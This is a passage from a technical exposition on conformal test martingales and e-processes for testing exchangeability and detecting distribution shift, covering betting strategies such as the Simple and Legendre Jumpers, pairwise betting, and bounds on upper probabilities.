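on that bin. With B = C = 10, suppose 20 of the first 100 p-values fell in the top bin. The next p-value will then multiply the capital by 30/20 = 1.5 if it falls there too.

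Vovk used these settings in the second standard demonstration, on 740 absences from work at a Brazilian courier company between 2007 and 2010. The data set has no designated label, so he chose disciplinary failure and described each absence by the employee's age, education and number of children. The p-values tended to be large, so power bets would have been a poor choice. Histogram bets turned a starting capital of 1 into 100.5 on the data in their original order and into 0.0084 after shuffling.

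A capital of 100.5 only just passes 100, the threshold for decisive evidence on Harold Jeffreys's scale. Other settings often gave more, and one variant with two extra attributes and 20 bins reached 3,447. Ville's inequality applies to each strategy if the bettor fixes it in advance, and to the average of such strategies, but not to the best of several picked afterwards. No variant produced evidence before about the 650th absence, so the company would have noticed the change only near the end of the three years.

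### The Simple Jumper

Histogram and plug-in bets learn from the whole past, which makes them slow to react if the distribution of the p-values changes again. The Simple Jumper, which Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) set out in *Retrain or not retrain*, uses the betting functions

f(p) = 1 + ε(p − 0.5), with ε = −1, 0 or 1.

Sceptic divides the capital equally among three accounts, one for each ε. The account with ε = −1 bets on small p-values, the one with ε = 1 bets on large p-values, and the third does not bet. Before each step, Sceptic takes 1% of the money in every account and shares it equally among all three. This keeps some money in each account, so Sceptic can later switch between betting on small and large p-values. The overall bet is a weighted average of the three accounts' betting functions, with weights fixed before the p-value is known, so it is also a betting function.

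A first p-value of 0.1 multiplies the money in the accounts by 1.4, 1 and 0.6. The total stays at 1, but nearly half of it is now in the account that bets on small p-values. If the second p-value is also 0.1, the total rises to about 1.11. The capital can grow by at most half in one step, but small gains accumulate. Vovk and colleagues trained a random forest to predict the quality ratings of white wines, then ran the Simple Jumper on 1,100 held-back white wines followed by 1,599 red ones. The capital began to rise sharply soon after the first red wine and reached about 10⁷⁰.

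A linear betting function has an expected value above 1 only if the mean of the p-values differs from 1/2, so the Simple Jumper gains nothing if the p-values move towards the middle of the interval, or towards both ends equally. *Conformal Test Martingales*, a tutorial for the Python package crepes, simulates 2,000 scores whose standard deviation drops partway through from 1 to about 0.26, while their mean hardly changes. The capital of the linear Simple Jumper never reaches 100, but a version with step functions reaches it at score 875. Neither kind of bet is always faster. On 2,200 molecules in order of their database numbers, the step functions raised an alarm at the 90th molecule and the linear functions at the 347th. On 11,613 house sales in date order, the linear functions raised an alarm at sale 7,633 and the step functions at sale 8,683.

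### The Legendre Jumper

*Betting on Moments* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) extends the Simple Jumper to changes that leave the mean of the p-values at 1/2. It replaces p − 0.5 with shifted Legendre polynomials on [0,1]. The first is 2p − 1, which gives back the Simple Jumper. The second is 6p² − 6p + 1, which equals 1 at p = 0 and p = 1 and −1/2 at p = 1/2. With ε = 1/2, the capital is multiplied by 1.5 if the p-value is 0 or 1 and by 0.75 if it is 1/2. With a negative ε, Sceptic bets on p-values near 1/2. The third polynomial responds to skewness. Each polynomial has integral 0 and stays between −1 and 1, so every ε from −1 to 1 gives a valid betting function.

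One can exploit several kinds of change at once by multiplying the bets of degrees 1, 2 and 3 and rescaling the product so that its integral is 1. With five values of ε for each degree, this needs 5³ = 125 accounts. Each account receives only 1/125 of the money that Sceptic redistributes at each step, which delays the response to a change. Hallberg Szabadváry calls this effect the "jumping tax". His variational version avoids it by running a separate jumper for each degree, with 15 accounts in all. At each step, it averages ε over each jumper's accounts, weighted by the money in them, and bets with the product of the three resulting functions.

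He tested these strategies on 6,497 wines, using the first 1,599 only for comparison and betting on the other 4,898. The table gives the base-10 logarithm of the final capital, so 2 means 100.

| Order of the wines | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Product of degrees 1–3 | Variational, degrees 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shuffled | −8.4 | −6.1 | −4.4 | −18.4 | −19.1 |
| red, then white | 39.4 | 10.4 | 1.1 | 50.9 | 49.3 |
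| white, then red | 32.4 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 40.5 | 38.3 |
| original | 56.2 | 15.8 | 19.9 | 89.1 | 88.9 |

The degree-1 jumper accounts for most of the evidence, and the higher degrees help mainly when combined with it. The variational version does almost as well as the full product. The losses on shuffled data, which Hallberg Szabadváry describes as modest, are large for a monitor that may run for a long time before anything changes. Starting from 10⁻¹⁹, the variational jumper would have to multiply its capital by 10²¹ to reach 100, while the degree-1 jumper would need a factor of about 10¹⁰.

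His composite version removes most of this loss. It divides the starting capital equally among five jumpers that redistribute different shares of their money at each step, from 0.01% to 100%. The jumper that redistributes everything always has equal amounts in its accounts, so its gains and losses cancel. It keeps its fifth of the starting capital, so the total never falls below 0.2. For the wines in their original order, the composite of variational jumpers reached about 10¹⁰⁰, which suggests that redistributing 1% per step was too slow for this change.

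Higher degrees help much less if one only wants an early alarm. In 3,000 runs on a change from white to red wines, the median delay before the capital reached 100 was 83 wines for the variational jumper with degrees 1 and 2, and 86 for the degree-1 jumper. At a threshold of a million, the median delays were 141 and 165. The choice of nonconformity score can matter more. In simulations by Vovk and colleagues on the same data set, using a random forest and a threshold of 100, the median delay was 222 wines with the absolute residual as the score and 70 with the signed residual.

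### Separating label shift from concept shift

A large capital shows that the data are not exchangeable, but not what has changed. *Testing for concept shift online* (Vovk, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of change in classification problems where the label causes the object, as a disease causes symptoms. In a label shift, the proportions of the labels change, for example when flu becomes more common. In a concept shift, the objects with a given label change, for example when a new variant of Covid-19 produces different symptoms. A classifier's error rate for each disease stays the same under a pure label shift but may change under a concept shift.

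The method computes two p-values at each step:

- The label p-value uses a score that depends only on the label. One such score is the average nonconformity score of all the observations with that label.
- The label-conditional p-value compares the new observation only with others that have the same label. If 90 of the first 1,000 digits are 7s, including the new one, and eight of the other 7s have higher scores, this p-value lies between 8/90 and 9/90.

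If the data are exchangeable, all these p-values are independent and uniform. The proof again works backwards from the last observation. Given the bag of all N observations, each is equally likely to have come last, so the last label p-value is uniform. Revealing the last label, say 7, fixes the label p-value. Each 7 in the bag is still equally likely to be the last observation, so the label-conditional p-value is also uniform given that label. We then reveal the last object, remove the observation from the bag, and repeat the argument for step N − 1.

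Sceptic can therefore bet on both p-values at each step and keep a separate capital for each. The product of the two capitals is a test martingale under exchangeability if the two p-values use separate random numbers to break ties. In general, the product of two test martingales need not be a test martingale.

For the postal digits, betting on the label-conditional p-values raised the capital to about 10¹⁰, and the rise began only with the 2,007 test images. Betting on the label p-values raised it to more than the 10¹⁸ reached by the undivided test. The product of these two capitals was far larger than the capital from the undivided test. In this experiment, a change in the frequencies of the digits was enough to explain the failure of exchangeability, although the digits' appearance changed as well.

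How the evidence divides between concept shift and label shift depends on the scores. When Vovk used only the distance to the nearest image of the same digit, he found more evidence of concept shift and less of label shift. Combining the best score for detecting each kind of shift gave a capital of 5.16 × 10⁴³. This figure is somewhat inflated, because he chose the scores after seeing the results and had picked the betting parameters partly for their performance on these digits. He also used the same random numbers for both p-values, though he found that these numbers had little effect on the capital.

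The test for concept shift does not need exchangeable labels. In a handwritten English letter, a "q" is almost always followed by a "u", so the characters are far from exchangeable. But the images of "a" may well be exchangeable among themselves, even for someone who knows the text. The label-conditional p-values are then still independent and uniform.

### Why the bets use p-values

Conformal e-values are already the payoffs of bets, so we can multiply them directly. Their product has expectation at most 1 at any step fixed in advance, because each bet in the backward game is fair or unfavourable given everything that came later. This guarantee can fail when a monitor watches the data forwards and stops when the evidence looks strong.

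In the earlier example of the fair coin, the first e-value is always 1. Suppose someone stops after two tosses if the second e-value is 0 or 2, each of which has probability 1/4. Otherwise they stop after three tosses, and the third e-value then has expectation 1.25. The expected product when they stop is 2/4 + 1.25/2 = 1.125. This exceeds 1, so the product is not an e-process and Ville's inequality does not apply to it.

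*Conformal e-prediction for change detection* (Vovk, 2020) nevertheless adapted conformal e-values to monitoring, and later work calls the running product of these e-values a conformal e-pseudomartingale. In the example of zeros and ones, Sceptic gets one by setting the odds using the actual share of 1s, including the new observation, instead of the expected share. The final capital is then about ten times larger, but the bet is no longer fixed before the observation arrives.

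*Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure* (2024) compares the two approaches and finds that their alarm statistics can be extremely close in practice, though the guarantee can fail for e-values. With p-values, averaging several test martingales also keeps the guarantee, which is useful when the form of the change is unknown. Averaging does not work this way for e-pseudomartingales.

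The disadvantage of p-values is that they need random numbers θₙ. If no scores are tied, θₙ changes the p-value by at most 1/n, so its effect soon becomes small. With binary data, where most scores are tied, a single p-value can depend heavily on θₙ, but over many steps the effects largely average out.

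## When accumulated bets lose their guarantee

A conformal e-value is a fair bet for someone who knows the later observations and the unordered past, whereas a monitor knows the ordered past. In the fair-coin example, this difference raised the expected product of the e-values from 1 to only 1.125, but the increase can be much larger in other cases.

### Multiplying conformal e-values forwards

A conformal e-pseudomartingale is the running product of conformal e-values. Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2020) prove in *Conformal e-testing* that, even when the data are IID, such a product can reach any given threshold c with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

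In their example the observations are 0s and 1s, and Sceptic stakes everything on the 1s in the bag. While the bag holds only 0s, Sceptic buys one ticket on each observation and gets the money back, so the capital stays at 1. If the first 1 arrives at step n, the bag then holds a single 1. A ticket on it costs 1/n, so Sceptic's capital of 1 buys n tickets. The e-value at this step is therefore n, and the capital rises from 1 to n.

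If 1s have probability 0.001, the first 99 observations are all 0s with probability 0.999⁹⁹, or about 0.906. In that case, the capital jumps to 100 or more when the first 1 arrives. If Ville's inequality held, the probability of the capital reaching 100 would be at most 0.01. The average wait for the first 1 is 1,000 steps, so someone who stops at that moment has an average capital of 1,000.

The capital usually falls to 0 at the next step and stays there, because Sceptic's whole stake is still on 1 when a 0 follows the first 1. At step 1,000, the capital is 0 with probability about 63%, still 1 with probability about 37%, and 1,000 or more with probability about 0.04%. Its expectation is exactly 1.

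At a step N fixed in advance, the product is still a valid e-value, and so is the average of several such products. Vovk and colleagues show that these averages can be powerful for binary data. If an event has probability at most δ under every exchangeable distribution, some average is at least 1/(Nδ) whenever the event happens. An auditor who examines exactly 1,000 observations can therefore use conformal e-values safely. This safety does not extend to a monitor that raises an alarm when the product first reaches 100, although CUSUM procedures built on the same e-values keep a weaker guarantee about how often false alarms occur.

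### A claim of anytime validity

Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) come to a different conclusion in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*. They prove that a conformal e-value has expectation at most 1 under exchangeability. They then comment that conformal methods based on e-values "inherit anytime-valid control", and that conformal e-values, unlike p-values, can be combined across time. They base the second claim on their theorem about mixing, stopping and rescaling evidence.

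The comment does not follow from the proof, because the proposition covers only a single step and the theorem applies to supermartingales, which conformal e-values need not form. The bet on 1s satisfies every assumption of the proposition, yet the e-value at the first 1 is 1,000 on average, so the guarantee fails even without multiplying e-values. It also fails if the e-values are averaged over time. If the first 1 arrives at step n, there have been n − 1 e-values equal to 1 and one equal to n. Their average is 2 − 1/n, which has an expectation of about 1.99 when the first 1 arrives.

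For online monitoring, the comparison with p-values is backwards, because smoothed conformal p-values are independent in the online protocol and bets on them do accumulate into a test martingale. In their discussion section, Polson and colleagues refer more cautiously to a path towards anytime-valid conformal prediction. Gauthier and colleagues follow one such path by computing each e-value from a fresh batch that is exchangeable given the earlier batches. The product of these e-values is then a test martingale, provided that stopping is allowed only between batches.

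### Why betting on the next observation fails

Ramdas and colleagues prove that, for binary data, Sceptic cannot detect any departure from exchangeability by betting directly on each new observation with the raw data as the record. Every test supermartingale for exchangeability in that record never increases.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose a bet multiplies the capital by a after a 1 and by b after a 0. The hypothesis includes IID coins of every bias p, so the bet must be fair or unfavourable for all of them:

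pa + (1 − p)b ≤ 1 for every p between 0 and 1.

Because p can be close to 1, a must be at most 1, and because p can be close to 0, b must be at most 1 too. In the ticket game, these limits correspond to a price of 1 for heads and 1 for tails. The earlier bet with factors 1.5 and 0.5 is fair for a fair coin, but it gains 40% per toss on average when p = 0.9.

Ramdas and colleagues prove the theorem through a property called fork-convexity. In the earlier mixture of a 30% coin and a 70% coin, someone picks one coin at random and tosses it forever. A fork allows a switch to the other coin along the way, which may depend on the tosses so far. If we use the 70% coin after each head and the 30% coin after each tail, heads and tails tend to cluster, so the data are no longer exchangeable. A set of distributions is fork-convex if it contains every distribution that such switches can produce from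 its members.

The proof has three steps:

1. The supermartingale condition concerns one toss at a time, and each toss in a fork comes from one of the original coins. A supermartingale under the original coins is therefore also a supermartingale under the fork.
2. With coins of every bias available, forks can approximate any distribution on binary sequences as closely as one likes. This includes a distribution that produces one particular sequence with certainty. The supermartingale property carries over to these limits.
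3. When the sequence is certain, the capital is not random, so a supermartingale cannot increase along it. This holds for every sequence.

As in the ticket game, bets placed toss by toss cannot enforce a constant bias. The result also limits the theorem that Polson and colleagues rely on, because they define e-processes as supermartingales. Under that definition, e-processes for binary exchangeability in the raw record can never grow.

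Conformal test martingales avoid this problem by using only the p-values, which do not fully reveal the data. With binary observations, for example, a p-value of 0.4 may come from a 0 or a 1, depending on the share of 1s so far. Given only the earlier p-values, the next one is uniformly distributed whatever the coin's bias, so Sceptic can find fair bets that are worth making. With binary data, this uniformity depends on the random numbers θₙ.

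### An e-process for exchangeability

The other option is to keep the raw record and give up the martingale property. Sceptic plays a separate game against each coin and counts only the smallest capital.

Suppose Sceptic suspects that the data will alternate strictly (0, 1, 0, 1 and so on). As long as the alternation lasts, Sceptic's capital against a coin of bias p is 1 divided by the probability that this coin gives to the data. The capital is smallest against the coin that fits the data best, where it equals 1 divided by the maximum likelihood. After four tosses, the best-fitting coin is fair and gives the data probability 1/16, so the smallest capital is 16. After a fifth alternating toss, it is about 29.

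The smallest capital across the games, one against each possible coin, is not a supermartingale. After 0, 1, 0, 1, another 0 would raise the smallest capital from 16 to 29. A coin with bias 0.1 produces that 0 with probability 0.9, so the expected next value is 0.9 × 29, or about 26, which is more than 16. But such a coin seldom produces 0, 1, 0, 1. Whichever coin is real, the capital in the game against it is a test martingale, and the smallest capital never exceeds it. The smallest capital therefore has expected value at most 1 at every stopping time. De Finetti's theorem extends this from IID to exchangeable data.

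To avoid guessing the exact pattern, Ramdas and colleagues replace strict alternation with all first-order Markov chains, in which the probability of a 1 depends only on the previous toss. Such a chain has two unknown probabilities, one for a 1 after a 0 and one for a 1 after a 1. They average the likelihood over both, giving each value θ the weight 1/(π√(θ(1 − θ))), known as Jeffreys' prior. This average is easy to compute one toss at a time. The first toss contributes a factor of 1/2. For each later toss, let m be the number of earlier moves from the same previous value, and let k be the number of those that led to the same new value. The toss contributes the factor (k + ½)/(m + 1). The e-process is then

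Rₜ = (product of the t factors) / ((n₁/t)^n₁ × (n₀/t)^n₀),

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of 1s and 0s so far.

After ten strictly alternating tosses, R is about 34, while a bettor who suspected the pattern from the start would have 1,024. In general, having to learn the chain reduces R by a factor roughly proportional to t. This reduction matters little in the long run, because R grows exponentially for every first-order chain that is not IID and cannot get stuck at one value.

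In simulations with IID coins, R falls roughly like 1/t, as it should. A more surprising result came from the set-up of Vovk's binary example, 10,000 independent tosses with 10% 1s in the first half and 40% in the second. Although the tosses are independent, a 1 is more likely than a 0 to come from the second half, so about 34% of 1s are followed by a 1, compared with 22% of 0s that are followed by a 1. This difference makes the e-process climb above 10²⁰. Vovk's conformal bets reached about 10¹⁹⁵ on such a stream. The e-process loses its evidence again if the tosses continue at 40% for long enough.

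The first-order e-process R misses dependence that does not show in first-order transitions. In the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, …, each value is followed equally often by a 0 and by a 1, so R tends to 0 although the sequence is perfectly predictable. A weighted average of e-processes for chains of order 1, 2, 3 and so on removes this weakness. The first-order version still easily rejected exchangeability for a record of 4,404 rainy and dry days in north London.

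Choe and Ramdas (2024), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, ran this e-process and the Simple Jumper on the same simulated data, with 1,000 runs of 2,500 tosses. When the data came from a Markov chain in which a 1 has probability 0.5 after a 0 and 0.4 after a 1, the e-process grew exponentially and the Simple Jumper did not grow. In the second simulation, the coin was fair except for 100 tosses, starting after toss 500, when it produced 1s only 20% of the time. The Simple Jumper's average capital reached about 10⁴, while the e-process stayed small. Detecting both kinds of departure requires both methods, but combining them is not straightforward.

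### Stopping on information outside the record

A conformal test martingale has expectation 1 at stopping times that depend only on the p-values. An operator who also looks at the raw data can choose a stopping time at which the expectation exceeds 1, even if the data are IID. Choe and Ramdas simulated an IID stream with 30% 1s and a strategy that multiplies the capital by p + 0.5 at each step. They stopped at the first run of five 0s. Over 10,000 simulations, the capital at stopping averaged 1.39, while the e-process averaged 0.25 at the same stopping times. Zeros tend to produce large p-values here, and the strategy bets on large p-values, so Sceptic's capital tends to grow during the run of 0s.

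Threshold alarms remain valid. Under exchangeability, the probability that the capital ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. An operator may therefore watch the data, stop for any reason and using any information, and still reject exchangeability at the 1% level if the capital is at least 100 when they stop.

The operator may no longer be able to treat the final capital as an e-value, which matters when someone wants to average it with other evidence or multiply it by the result of a later experiment. The same problem prevents a simple average of the conformal martingale and the e-process from being an e-process. Even two conformal martingales computed from the same data can have this problem if they use different random numbers, because each then has its own record.

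Choe and Ramdas repair the guarantee with an adjuster, a function that discounts the highest capital reached so far. Let M be this maximum. Because threshold alarms are valid however the operator stops, 1/M is a valid p-value at any such time, and the functions that turn p-values into e-values apply to it. Averaging the family κp^(κ−1) over κ gives

A(M) = (M − 1 − ln M) / (ln M)².

A maximum of 100 becomes an e-value of about 4.5, 10,000 becomes about 118, and a million becomes about 5,200. Sceptic needs a maximum of about 8,100 to get an e-value of 100. Choe and Ramdas also prove that, in a precise sense, any method that works for every e-process must use adjusters.

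In the simulation with five 0s, adjustment lowers the average from 1.39 to 0.60. The adjusted capital can then be averaged with the Markov e-process, and this combination grew in both simulations where one method had failed. During the temporary change, the combination reached about 10², compared with 10⁴ for the Simple Jumper. After the coin became fair again, the combination kept this evidence because the adjuster uses the maximum capital so far, while the Simple Jumper's capital declined. Choe and Ramdas also applied the combination to days with unusually large moves in the S&P 500 share index from 2019 to 2023. Most of the evidence came from the Markov e-process around March 2020 and from the adjusted conformal martingale in 2022.

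The adjustment is worthwhile only for someone who needs an e-value. For a monitor that only sounds an alarm at a threshold set in advance, it would increase the required capital from 100 to 8,100 without adding protection against false alarms.

### Betting on pairs

The record can also be coarsened much less. Saha and Ramdas (2023), in *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting*, group the observations into successive pairs. Before each bet, Sceptic learns the two values in the next pair but not their order. Under exchangeability, both orders have probability 1/2, whatever came before. Sceptic uses past observations to estimate the probability of each order, and if the estimate for the actual order was L, the capital is multiplied by 2L. If the two values are equal, there is no bet.

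This avoids the powerlessness theorem because the capital changes only once every two observations. For a coin of any bias, the pairs 0, 1 and 1, 0 are equally probable, so multiplying the capital by 1.2 for one order and by 0.8 for the other is fair whatever the bias. A bet on a single toss is fair for every bias only if it leaves the capital unchanged.

In return, the operator may stop only after complete pairs. Suppose the coin is fair, and the next bet multiplies the capital by 1.2 if the pair is (0, 1), by 0.8 if it is (1, 0), and by 1 otherwise. An operator who sees the first toss of the pair can stop if it is 1, reporting the capital from before the pair, and continue if it is 0. The expected factor is then ½ × 1 + ½ × (½ × 1 + ½ × 1.2) = 1.05.

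Pairwise betting also works for continuous data, where the Markov e-process does not apply. Saha and Ramdas fit a model in which each observation is a multiple of the previous one plus noise, and use it to estimate the probability of each possible order of a pair. The bets remain valid even if the model is poor, though they are weaker. With this method, they found strong evidence against exchangeability in hourly measurements of all six air pollutants at a station in Beijing.

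For binary Markov chains, they derive the exact long-run growth rate. The table shows how many tosses it takes to multiply the capital by 100, once Sceptic has learned the chain, for each of the four chains they simulated. The numbers come from their formula and the corresponding one for the e-process.

| Probability that a toss repeats the previous one | Markov e-process | Pairwise betting |
|---|---|---|
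| 0.1 | 13 | 28 |
| 0.4 | 229 | 762 |
| 0.6 | 229 | 1,144 |
| 0.9 | 13 | 250 |

Capital from pairwise betting grows slowest relative to the e-process when each toss usually matches the one before, because most pairs then contain two equal values and leave nothing to bet on. In the simulations, with ten runs per chain, pairwise betting grew capital faster than the Simple Jumper for three of the four chains. Betting on the order within each group of three observations often speeds up growth, but the operator can then stop only after every third observation.

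Bets on the order within pairs, however, can provide little evidence of an abrupt change between two IID regimes. Unless a pair straddles the change, both its observations come from the same regime, so their two orders are equally probable. A bet on the one straddling pair can at most double the capital. Conformal bets compare new observations with the whole past, so they can keep gaining long after such a change.

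## How much evidence conformal betting can find

A conformal test martingale depends on the data only through the p-values, so it may miss evidence that other tests could find. Vovk measures this loss for binary sequences of a fixed length N by comparing three upper probabilities of the same event. He first presented the work in 2019 at a symposium on imprecise probabilities.

### Three upper probabilities

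Let E be a set of binary sequences of length N, which someone specifies before seeing the data.

- The upper IID probability of E is the highest probability that a coin of any bias gives to E.
- The upper exchangeability probability is the highest probability that any exchangeable distribution gives to E.
- The upper conformal probability is the least starting capital from which some conformal martingale ends with at least 1 on every sequence in E. The bet must succeed whatever the random numbers θₙ are, apart from exceptions of probability zero.

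The first two definitions use sets of probability measures. The third uses betting and follows the definition of hedging prices in the ticket game.

The upper IID probability is never higher than the upper exchangeability probability, because tosses of any coin are exchangeable. The upper exchangeability probability is never higher than the upper conformal probability, because conformal bets are fair under every exchangeable distribution, so the expected final capital equals the starting capital. If the final capital is at least 1 whenever E happens, its expectation is at least the probability of E, and so is the starting capital.

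By Cournot's principle, an event of very small upper probability discredits the hypothesis if it happens. If the three numbers are close, a conformal bet against the same event will also multiply the bettor's capital by a large factor. The gap between the numbers measures how much evidence we lose by using only conformal bets.

### The sequence 0011

Suppose N = 4 and E contains only the sequence 0011. A coin with bias p produces this sequence with probability p²(1 − p)², which is highest for a fair coin, so the upper IID probability is 1/16. Under an exchangeable distribution, all six sequences with two 1s are equally probable, so the upper exchangeability probability is 1/6.

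For the conformal bet, Sceptic uses each observation as its own score and stakes everything at each step on the p-values that the next digit of 0011 can produce:

1. The first 0 can produce any p-value between 0 and 1. There is nothing to bet on, and the capital is multiplied by 1.
2. The second 0 ties with the first, so the same is true.
3. The first 1 has a higher score than both 0s, so its p-value is at most 1/3. Sceptic stakes everything on this range and triples the capital.
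4. The second 1 ties with the first, so its p-value is at most 1/2. Sceptic doubles the capital.

The capital grows sixfold in total, so a starting capital of 1/6 is enough. The upper conformal probability is therefore also 1/6. Vovk calls such bets reckless because Sceptic loses everything if a single p-value falls outside the chosen range. Under exchangeability, the last two p-values fall in the chosen ranges with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, so a sixfold return is fair.

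For this event, restricting oneself to conformal bets loses no evidence beyond what is lost in moving from IID to exchangeability, which raises the upper probability by a factor of 8/3. The factor is 8/3 because an exchangeable distribution can give exactly two 1s in four tosses every time, while a fair coin does so with probability 3/8.

All three numbers differ for N = 3 and the set {001, 011}. If a coin lands 1 with probability p, this set has probability p(1 − p)² + p²(1 − p) = p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. The upper exchangeability probability is 1/3, because the set contains one of the three sequences with a single 1 and one of the three with two 1s.

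The upper conformal probability is 1/2. With the same score as before, 001 produces a third p-value of at most 1/3, and 011 produces a second p-value of at most 1/2 and a third of at most 2/3. Sceptic must finish with capital of at least 1 on all these combinations of p-values. The combinations for 001 have probability 1/3. The combinations for 011 not already counted have a second p-value of at most 1/2 and a third between 1/3 and 2/3, so they add 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, for a total of 1/2. No other score gives a lower total.

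The gap between 1/3 and 1/2 arises because the bet must succeed for every θ. If the final capital only had to average at least 1 over the random numbers, Sceptic could start with 1/3, stake everything on the second p-value being at most 1/2, and then stake everything on the third being at most 1/3. Sceptic would end with 2 after winning both bets. Each sequence produces such p-values half of the time, so the average would be 1. Vovk suggests the most natural definition of upper conformal probability might use the random numbers in some such way.

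### Bounds on the gaps

Vovk proves two bounds that hold for every set E of binary sequences of length N:

upper exchangeability probability ≤ 1.5√N × upper IID probability,

upper conformal probability ≤ N × upper exchangeability probability.

The first bound follows from the fact that an exchangeable distribution makes all sequences with the same number of 1s equally probable. The upper exchangeability probability of E is therefore the largest share, over all k, of the sequences with k 1s that belong to E. For the k with the largest share, a coin with bias k/N also makes these sequences equally probable, and it produces exactly k 1s with probability at least 1/(1.5√N). The coin therefore gives E a probability of at least 1/(1.5√N) times the upper exchangeability probability. The constant 1.5 is close to the best possible, since it must be at least √2 ≈ 1.41 when N = 2 and E contains only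 the sequence 01.

The second bound uses reckless bets. On a sequence with k 1s, the factors multiply to N!/(k!(N − k)!), the number of sequences with k 1s. Sceptic can therefore open one account for each sequence in E and put 1 divided by this number into it. For each k, the total cost of the accounts is the fraction of sequences with k 1s that belong to E, which is at most the upper exchangeability probability. Apart from the trivial case where E contains the sequence of all 0s, there are at most N values of k, so all the accounts together cost at most N times the upper exchangeability probability. If all the sequences in E have the same number of 1s, there is only one value of k, and the upper conformal and exchangeability probabilities are equal.

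Together, the bounds give a factor of 1.5N^1.5, or about 47,000 for N = 1,000. The table shows how much some conformal bet is then certain to gain if the event happens.

| Upper probability of the event | Gain if this is the IID probability | Gain if this is the exchangeability probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | no guarantee | 10-fold |
| 10⁻⁶ | 21-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 10⁻⁹ | about 21,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |

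Kolmogorov, who studied the binary case in the 1960s, would have considered the three probabilities close because he measured evidence by the logarithm of the probability. A particular sequence of 1,000 tosses can have a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 1,000 bits of evidence, and a factor of 47,000 changes that by less than 16 bits. But a probability of 10⁻⁹ is only about 30 bits, so the same factor removes more than half of the evidence. Vovk calls the accuracy of his bounds "far from meaningful in practice".

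### Evidence in the counts

Conformal betting cannot find all evidence against the IID hypothesis. Vovk points out that exactly 500 heads in 1,000 coin tosses is significant evidence against IID tosses, because no coin produces this count with probability above 2.52%. Yet the upper exchangeability probability and the upper conformal probability of this count are both 1. This is the most extreme case for 1,000 binary observations.

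The same example shows why conformal tests need exchangeability. Suppose we score each of 1,000 different numbers as one if it exceeds the median of the others and zero otherwise. Exactly half of the scores are then ones, even if the numbers are IID. A test that rejects the IID hypothesis whenever it sees exactly 500 ones has an error probability of at most 2.52% on IID data, but it always rejects when applied to these scores. A test that is valid for all exchangeable data avoids this problem, because the scores of exchangeable data are exchangeable.

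The gap between IID and exchangeability widens when observations can take more values. Vovk shows that with K possible values, the largest ratio between the two upper probabilities grows like N^((K−1)/2). For 1,000 observations, his formula gives a ratio of about 40 for two values, 1,200 for three and 10¹² for ten. For example, no IID distribution gives a probability above 10⁻¹² to the event that 1,000 digits include each of the ten digits exactly 100 times, but an exchangeable distribution can make it certain. If there are at least as many possible values as observations, the largest ratio is Nᴺ/N!, and the earlier example of the shuffled numbers from 1 to N reaches it.

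### Conformal e-tests at a fixed sample size

Vovk and colleagues use the term "conformal e-test" for an average of products of conformal e-values. The N-fold bound given earlier for these tests is the counterpart of the second bound above. The upper conformal e-probability of E is the least α for which some conformal e-test is at least 1/α on every sequence in E. It is never below the upper exchangeability probability.

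The proof of the N-fold bound is similar to the one for martingales. For the sequence 0011, Sceptic bets on the bag instead of the p-value, and the e-values are again 1, 1, 3 and 2. For a set of sequences with the same number of 1s, the average of their e-tests attains the upper exchangeability probability.

Conformal e-tests need no random numbers, and they can find more evidence than conformal martingales. For the set {001, 011}, Sceptic can stake everything on the 1s in each bag. The e-values are 1, 1 and 3 for 001, and 1, 2 and 3/2 for 011, so the product is 3 for both sequences. The upper conformal e-probability is therefore 1/3, compared with 1/2 for conformal martingales. Sceptic does better because each bet can depend on a bag that already includes the new observation, but the guarantee then holds only at a fixed sample size.

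### From a bound to a usable bet

Both N-fold bounds guarantee that a successful bet exists, but a bettor could rarely place the bet used in the proof. The bettor would have to specify E in advance and keep a separate account for every sequence in E. Even if E held just one in a billion of the 1,000-digit binary sequences with exactly 500 1s, the bet would need about 10²⁹⁰ accounts.

The bets are also designed for a particular N, and the guarantee weakens as N grows. For a million observations, the combined factor is 1.5 billion. The proofs also account separately for each possible number of 1s, and each one weakens the guarantee. With images or real numbers, they would have to account for every possible bag of observations, and there are far too many, often infinitely many, for a useful bound.

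In practice, conformal bets can do much better than the bounds suggest. Vovk applied Bartels's ratio test, a standard test for a fixed sample size, to the nonconformity scores of the postal digits. The p-value was 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ with the ordinary distance between images and 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ with a more sophisticated one. The most successful online bet on these digits reached 4.71 × 10¹⁸, which corresponds to a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

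### Predictors that are valid only for IID data

When the data are IID, conformal prediction loses little by assuming only exchangeability. Ilia Nouretdinov, Vladimir V'yugin and Gammerman proved a version of this in 2003, but with unspecified constants. Vovk's *Universality of conformal prediction under the assumption of randomness* (2025) gives explicit ones.

Suppose a predictor gives each possible label an e-value that is valid for IID data, and its output does not depend on the order of the n earlier observations. To convert it into a conformal e-predictor, let each of the n + 1 observations in the bag take a turn as the new one. Then divide the original e-value by the average e-value over these turns. In classification with two labels, the theorem states that, for IID data, the expectation of

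(original e-value of the false label) / (conformal e-value of the false label)

is at most e ≈ 2.72. By Markov's inequality, the original e-value is less than about 54 times the conformal one with probability at least 95%.

The ratio is the average we divided by, which depends only on the bag and is itself an e-value against the IID hypothesis. If we flip each label in an IID sample independently with probability 1/(n + 1), the sample is still IID, so its average has expectation at most 1. Exactly one label flips with probability at least 1/e, and given that this happens, the expected average is at most e. Each label is equally likely to be the one that flips, so by symmetry the same bound holds if we flip only the last label, which gives the bag for the false label.

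The constant cannot be lower in general. After 19 zeros in a row, the conformal e-value against a 1 is at most 20, whereas an IID predictor can give an e-value of 53. The IID e-value is 2.65 times larger because no coin has more than a 38% chance of giving exactly one 1 in 20 tosses.

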